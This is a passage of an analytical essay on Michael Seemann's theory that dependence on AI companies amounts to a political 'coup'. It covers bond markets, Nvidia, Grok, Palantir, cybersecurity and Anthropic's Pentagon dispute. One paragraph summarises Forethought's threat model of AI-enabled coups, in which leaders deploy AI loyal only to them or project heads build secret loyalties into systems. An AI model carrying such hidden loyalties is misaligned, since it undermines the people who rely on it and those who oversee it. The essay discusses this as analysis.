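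The hyperscalers have excellent credit ratings, so Seemann attributes this gap mainly to the number of bonds they are selling. Pension funds and insurers that buy long-term government bonds can buy these instead, so the government must offer more interest to find buyers. Since almost every other borrower pays the government's rate plus a premium, everyone's rates go up. Seemann thinks the race between AI companies has made them borrow almost regardless of the interest rate. He concludes that if the US government does the same, rates will rise until nobody else can afford to borrow.

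The mechanism is plausible, but the two spreads are poor evidence for it. In the passage Seemann quotes, Reuters also reports that investors were cautious about AI bonds and were bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. So far, the AI companies themselves seem to be paying the higher interest that comes from issuing so many bonds. Both groups pay a premium on top of the government's interest rate, so any harm to other borrowers would appear in that rate. Reuters does report upward pressure on it, but Seemann himself describes how war in the Gulf has raised inflation and the Federal Reserve has raised rates in response, and we can't tell from the spreads how much AI has added.

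The amounts are large but not overwhelming. American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about $2.9 trillion a year, so $420 billion would be roughly 15 percent of the annual total. Seemann's final step is also too strong, because not all AI companies can ignore the interest rate. A neocloud that has to pay 15 percent interest will run out of money long before a profitable manufacturer does, and even Microsoft has shown that it can postpone construction.

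### What would survive a crash

An industry that depends on borrowing may seem an unlikely centre of lasting power. In November 2026 the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell to at least 10 percent below its peak. Huang's return brought relief, but one investment officer told Reuters that it "doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with". His doubts proved right for at least the next two weeks. On 4 December the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,187, slightly lower than a week before Huang resigned, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026).

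Companies cannot cut their spending as fast as investors can sell shares. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry because companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were financially so strong. They are strong, but the building boom has since pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, spending more than their businesses bring in. Some of the big companies' profits also come from AI developers that lose money. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog calculated that in one quarter of 2025, OpenAI's loss equalled 65 percent of the combined growth in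 underlying earnings at Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

A fall in a company's share price does not in itself make anyone less dependent on it. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value between October and late November, but its customers did not gain another supplier, so by Seemann's definition its power over them stayed the same.

A real crash could leave developers with fewer alternatives or with more. If lenders abandoned the neoclouds, the richest hyperscalers could buy their data centres cheaply, and developers would have fewer companies to rent computing from. But a crash could also leave so many unused chips that computing became cheap for everybody, which would help anyone who wanted to run an open-weight model. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies could similarly use fibre-optic cables for far less than it had cost to lay them.

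Chips lose their value much faster than cables, however. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A company that bought the same amount of computing power every quarter would see its share of new capacity fall by 60 percent within a year. Whoever bought up bankrupt data centres would therefore have to keep investing to stay important, which favours companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. The neoclouds lack such profits, and OpenAI and Anthropic still rely heavily on investors, although Anthropic now has another source of money after what Seemann calls the largest stock market flotation in history. The hyperscalers' power is therefore probably fairly stable, even if many of the companies that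 now depend on them are not.

Michael Jacobides argues in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* (2026) that the boom depends on who keeps the gains from AI, not on who runs Nvidia. In *Silicon Empires*, Nick Srnicek, who also wrote *Platform Capitalism*, likewise asks where the value of AI ends up. His earlier essay, *Data, Compute, Labour*, argued that computing power and skilled staff matter more for control of AI than large stores of data. Seemann's account of chips and credit fits that argument well, and better than Seemann's earlier claim that AI companies had captured language. But Srnicek is mainly interested in which companies turn their position into profit, while Seemann also counts positions that are not yet profitable as power. OpenAI can lose billions and still be powerful in Seemann's sense, because Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia have all invested on the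 assumption that it will keep buying.

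## From economic dependency to political power

Seemann calls the political result of these dependencies a coup. His essay on the subject, on his blog ctrl+verlust, is titled "KI ist ein Coup: Das Internet, generative Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der Demokratie" ("AI is a coup: the internet, generative artificial intelligence and the future of democracy"). When Claudia Hamm's anthology *Gott spielen* ("Playing God") reprinted it, Seemann added a postscript because so much had happened since he wrote it.

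Seemann still used the term "platform power" in the title of a lecture he gave in Leipzig on 12 November 2025, "Von Plattformmacht zum KI-Coup" ("From platform power to the AI coup"). The lecture covers platforms, supply chains and AI. His chapter in *KI und Demokratie* discusses supply chains, then platforms, then AI. Including supply chains extends the argument of his 2021 book, because a buyer can depend on the maker of a single part even where there is no network effect, as AI developers depend on Nvidia.

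In *Krasse Links No 47*, from March 2025, Seemann counts himself among the "left-wing cranks" who are watching "a coup under the cover of the entrepreneur story" in the United States under Donald Trump. The entrepreneur is Elon Musk. Seemann thinks people who own technology and capital are taking over public power while most of the public still sees them as successful businessmen, and that this harms liberal democracy, in Europe too.

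Other writers use the word "coup" differently. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is about a literal seizure of power by a very small group or even one person. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wrote *The Tech Coup*, discussed in an interview with Project Syndicate how companies take on work "normally assumed by states". In *The Coup*, Watters reports that the journalist Brian Merchant described Musk's role in the American government as an AI coup. Seemann has much the same people in mind as Merchant, but he explains their power more as Schaake does, by what states have come to need from them.

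In his newsletters, Seemann argues that European states and their citizens rely on technology owned by a few American companies, which can change it whenever they like. These companies have also allied themselves with the American government, which *Krasse Links No 48* places on the side of "oligarchic autocracies" against liberal democracies. In his account, the companies and the government can together use Europe's dependence to make it give up its own rules without military force.

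### Grok, Google and the threat to withhold chips

There is good evidence that owners can change what people rely on. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered that the biggest threat was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of Musk's.

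The *New York Times*, which Seemann quotes in *Krasse Links No 66*, compared Grok's answers over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Musk could change a single answer overnight, but he could not shift the whole model to the positions he wanted. Seemann calls Grok Musk's "Nazi mass-speech-act weapon", a much stronger claim than these tests support.

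Trump put explicit pressure on Europe in the summer of 2025. He threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and threatened to stop selling them technology and chips. At the start of September the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, stepped in at the last moment to stop the European Commission from penalising Google over its advertising business. Seemann called this the EU's official submission as a "vassal state". He wrote that Europe was now paying tribute and giving up its legal self-determination.

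The Commission gave in to American pressure for a few days. On 5 September it fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump responded with new threats. The pressure had delayed the decision and may have influenced the amount, but a vassal would not have imposed the fine at all.

Companies that need political favours have influence, but they also depend on whoever grants them. Google stood to benefit in this episode, but only the American government could have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Europe. The help Meta received also relied on government power. The State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreign officials who restrict Americans' speech online, and according to Reuters the administration considered sanctions against the EU officials responsible for the Digital Services Act, Europe's law on large platforms.

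### Palantir's programme

Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded, sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. In April 2026 it posted a list of political theses on X. In *Krasse Links No 83*, Seemann considers the list perhaps the clearest statement of the "techno-fascist" programme, alongside the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto.

Palantir argues that free societies need hard power, that this century's hard power will be "built on software", and that deterrence based on AI will replace nuclear deterrence. It wants to undo the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan, defends Musk against mockery, and describes some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive". Seemann sees militarism, AI hype and cultural chauvinism in this. He predicts that this agenda will dominate after Trump, under politicians such as J. D. Vance and Marco Rubio. He writes that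 Europeans will then be relieved that "the adults are back" and sign every contract put in front of them.

The text is also an advertisement, since a company that sells military software has an interest in persuading governments that software wins wars. The contracts matter more to Seemann's theory than the theses do. He had already objected in March 2025, when German states were using the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents them, to push for police forces across the country to use Palantir. He argues against the purchase in No 48 partly because of Thiel's politics and partly because the police would bind themselves by contract and hand over sensitive data.

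The second part of the argument is stronger. A police force that has moved its records and routines into one company's software would have no good alternative even if the company's founder were firmly committed to democracy. Thiel's views only add a reason to worry about how someone might use this dependence.

Seemann's forecast about Europe deserves some caution. In the same issue in which he objected to Palantir, he wrote, "Read my lips: there will be no agents," a prediction that OpenAI's research agents have since proved wrong.

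### Breaking the internet and selling the repair

The companies that build the strongest models also warn most loudly about what those models can do to computer security. Sam Altman of OpenAI doubts that anyone will manage to patch every flaw, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic warns of a "vulnerability tsunami". OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme searches open-source software for defects. Zeb Larson argued in *Fast Company* that this is a business model: "Break the internet, then sell the fix." Seemann repeats the charge in *Krasse Links No 94*, comparing OpenAI and Anthropic to mafia bosses who sit beside a drop they have created and offer themselves as the solution.

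A protection racket works because the racketeer attacks those who don't pay, which neither company does. The companies also didn't put the flaws into the software. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, points this out in an interview that Seemann quotes in the same issue: "We were never secure. It was all a fantasy."

But Stamos also explains that only a few hundred people in the world used to be able to do the hardest work of finding and exploiting flaws. Now he can take a Microsoft security update, work out which flaw it repairs and write a reliable attack on it with the computer on his desk, although this still takes skill. Seemann adds that as attacks become cheaper, the cost of maintaining every system rises sharply. AI companies have therefore made old flaws more dangerous, and they can earn money from the extra maintenance. This part of the charge is fair, but it applies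 to the whole industry, since open-weight models would soon give attackers similar abilities even if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped.

The two companies' conduct in December 2026 fits the charge less well. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. The newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

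Those standards are public, and anyone can use them without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Some customers will no doubt pay for help with the switch, but they can hire other people.

The statement does show a different kind of power. Two companies knew about a weakness in systems that the whole world uses, and they chose who would hear of it first. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the Americans briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). A government without such a briefing had to trust the companies' word or find the flaw itself. Keeping the method secret was probably right, because publishing it would have helped attackers before anyone could switch. But the secrecy left other states dependent on Washington and two private laboratories,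 and that dependence is much closer to Seemann's main argument than the mafia is.

### The accident still to come

In a 2026 podcast, *Warum wir abhängiger sind als wir denken* ("Why we are more dependent than we think"), Seemann explained his whole theory in an hour and a half and, by his own account, ended up rather apocalyptic. No 83 gives one reason for his pessimism. The philosopher Paul Virilio said every technology produces its own kind of accident, and Seemann adds that the accident can take decades to happen. He is convinced we have not yet seen the real accident of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

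Seemann does not say what it will be, but his example is a driver who stopped paying attention. Raffi Krikorian, a former Uber manager now at Mozilla, was in an accident while his Tesla was driving itself with his children in the car, on a route he had driven hundreds of times. Krikorian cites research showing that people who had used adaptive cruise control for a month were more than six times as likely to look at their phones. Drivers also need five to eight seconds to take over properly. With chatbots, mistakes often go unnoticed at first. Seemann says they add up as "attention debt" until something breaks.

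To account for such failures, he extends his formula for the value of a path:

Q = p × U_gelingt + (1 − p) × U_scheitert

The value of a path now depends on the chance of success, the yield of success and U_scheitert, the value of failure, which can be negative. Suppose a company hands a task to an AI system that succeeds 95 percent of the time. Success is worth 100 and failure is worth −1,000, so the path is worth 95 minus 50, or 45. If the company treats 95 percent as certainty, it will value the path at 100. If it knows the odds but doesn't know how much it would lose from failure, it will make a similar mistake and value the path at 95.

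Seemann thinks people do the first of these every day, and accuses the industry of encouraging the second. The journalists' cooperative Investigate Europe, working with Tech Policy Press, found that the European Commission had copied a secrecy clause drafted by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope into a 2024 regulation. The Commission collects figures on the energy and water use of individual data centres, but the clause lets the public see only national totals. Ten legal scholars said this might violate the Aarhus Convention, which guarantees access to environmental information. Seemann calls the result a strategically disabled U_scheitert.

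The clause is probably the best evidence in Seemann's newsletters that the companies have political power of their own, because Microsoft got it without needing a threat from Trump. Europe's plan to triple its data-centre capacity within five years may have made the Commission more accommodating, but industries without platforms have also long drafted clauses for legislators.

In these arguments, Seemann takes no position on whether AI could wipe out humanity, or on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. When he mentions artificial general intelligence, he treats it as a project or belief of powerful people. In No 66 he calls it "neocolonial", and in No 47 he mocks Musk for expecting to control "the AGI god" soon.

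### Conspirators or competitors

A coup needs people who intend to take power, but dependency can grow without them. Most customers of Microsoft or OpenAI signed up because they wanted the product. Seemann answers a similar objection in No 94, though he is writing there about the German debate on Israel, not AI. He describes a "cartel" that excludes certain opinions and explains that its members need no secret deals (or at least not only those) to coordinate, because each expects the others to treat the same opinions as taboo.

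The same reasoning could explain why so many governments and companies buy AI at once. Each expects the others to buy it and fears falling behind. But Seemann already calls this hegemony, which doesn't require anyone to seize anything. "Coup" better fits Musk's attempt to control Grok's politics, because Musk intended the result and said so in public. When Seemann applies "coup" to AI as a whole, he extends the intent he can show in some cases to many where he can't.

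The companies also want different things. Palantir wants military deterrence built on AI, while Anthropic has fought its own government over military uses. They compete for staff as well. Within days of joining Meta, Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the employment papers. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. By Seemann's own measure, Zhao had a much better fallback than Mark Zuckerberg.

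Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with the theory. The company had asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

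The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument is very close to Seemann's idea of a control regime. An operator that can change a system after delivery has power over its users, which is why the Pentagon did not want Anthropic as a supplier. The Pentagon could be strict because several other companies offer strong models.

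Someone who accepts Seemann's account could reply that the coup unites the government with the companies loyal to it, so punishing a disobedient company fits the pattern. In No 66, Seemann quotes the writer Cory Doctorow on "Wilhoit's Law", which describes a politics in which the law protects one group without binding it and binds another without protecting it. Meta, whose cause the State Department took up, would then belong to the first group and Anthropic to the second.

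This reply makes the word "coup" defensible, but it means the government is in charge. If Trump can reward one company and blacklist another, Washington has much more power over the companies than they have over it. Showing the reverse would require a case in which a government wanted to drop an AI supplier but could not.

### What would reduce the dependence

Seemann gave his Leipzig lecture at a conference on digital sovereignty, but he is wary of the term, which is the usual European name for the remedy to this dependency. He told the German news site Netzpolitik that sovereignty goes back to the claims of absolute monarchs and is less about independence than about control, over a territory or over one's room for manoeuvre. A government could therefore gain a great deal of digital sovereignty while its citizens became just as dependent on the government as they had been on others.

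By his own measure, dependency depends on the quality of the alternative. Suppose a ministry's work is worth 100 with an American cloud service such as Microsoft's and 40 without it. A European service worth 85 would cut the ministry's dependency from 60 to 15, even if the ministry never switched. But if both services run on Nvidia's chips, an American ban on chip exports would affect both. The European service would therefore make the ministry less dependent on Microsoft but hardly protect it from the US government, which threatened such a ban in 2025.

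Tech Policy Press' *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* explains why alternatives are harder to build than they used to be. On the early internet, users could leave a service or start their own version because nobody owned the underlying protocols. AI systems, by contrast, are centralised and need a lot of capital. Open-weight models restore some of this freedom to anyone with enough hardware to run them. The strongest are Chinese, so a European ministry might only exchange one foreign supplier for another, although China could not switch off a copy the ministry already had.

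In *Die Margen der Kunst* ("The margins of art"), a talk at a 2025 Berlin conference on digital culture, Seemann called on people in the arts to pool their strength in alliances, associations and unions. A musician who joins a union still needs the streaming platform just as much as before, but the platform's position changes, because it would notice ten thousand musicians leaving together, though not one leaving alone.

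This remedy is weaker against AI companies because they have already trained their models on existing work, and a strike can withhold only future work. The economist Alex Imas, whom Seemann discusses in No 83, is more hopeful about the demand for human work. In an experiment with art prints, human-made pictures gained 44 percent in value when only one copy existed, while AI-generated ones gained 21 percent. Imas expects people to spend more of their money on services valued partly for their human element, such as care, teaching and live performance. Seemann replies that a few people whose attention nobody can replace will earn enormous sums, while a far larger group will barely earn enough to live on. This larger group would have the least to withhold in a strike, although it most needs a union.

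Anyone who refuses a service has, by definition, no dependency on it, because they are already living with the fallback. They give up whatever the service would have added. This loss is usually smallest at the start, before staff have forgotten the old methods and moved their files. That is a good argument for turning down Palantir before the police have adopted it, but the argument is weaker afterwards.

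Universities face the same choice with student essays. Clay Shirky, writing in the *New York Times*, suggests that they return to oral examinations, because lecturers cannot reliably stop or detect the use of AI. Seemann imagined much the same in a scenario set in 2033, which he included in his 2023 study. Oral examinations keep students in practice at explaining their ideas without help. But an examiner can question only one student at a time, and Seemann fears that getting a proper education will then depend even more on being able to pay for it.
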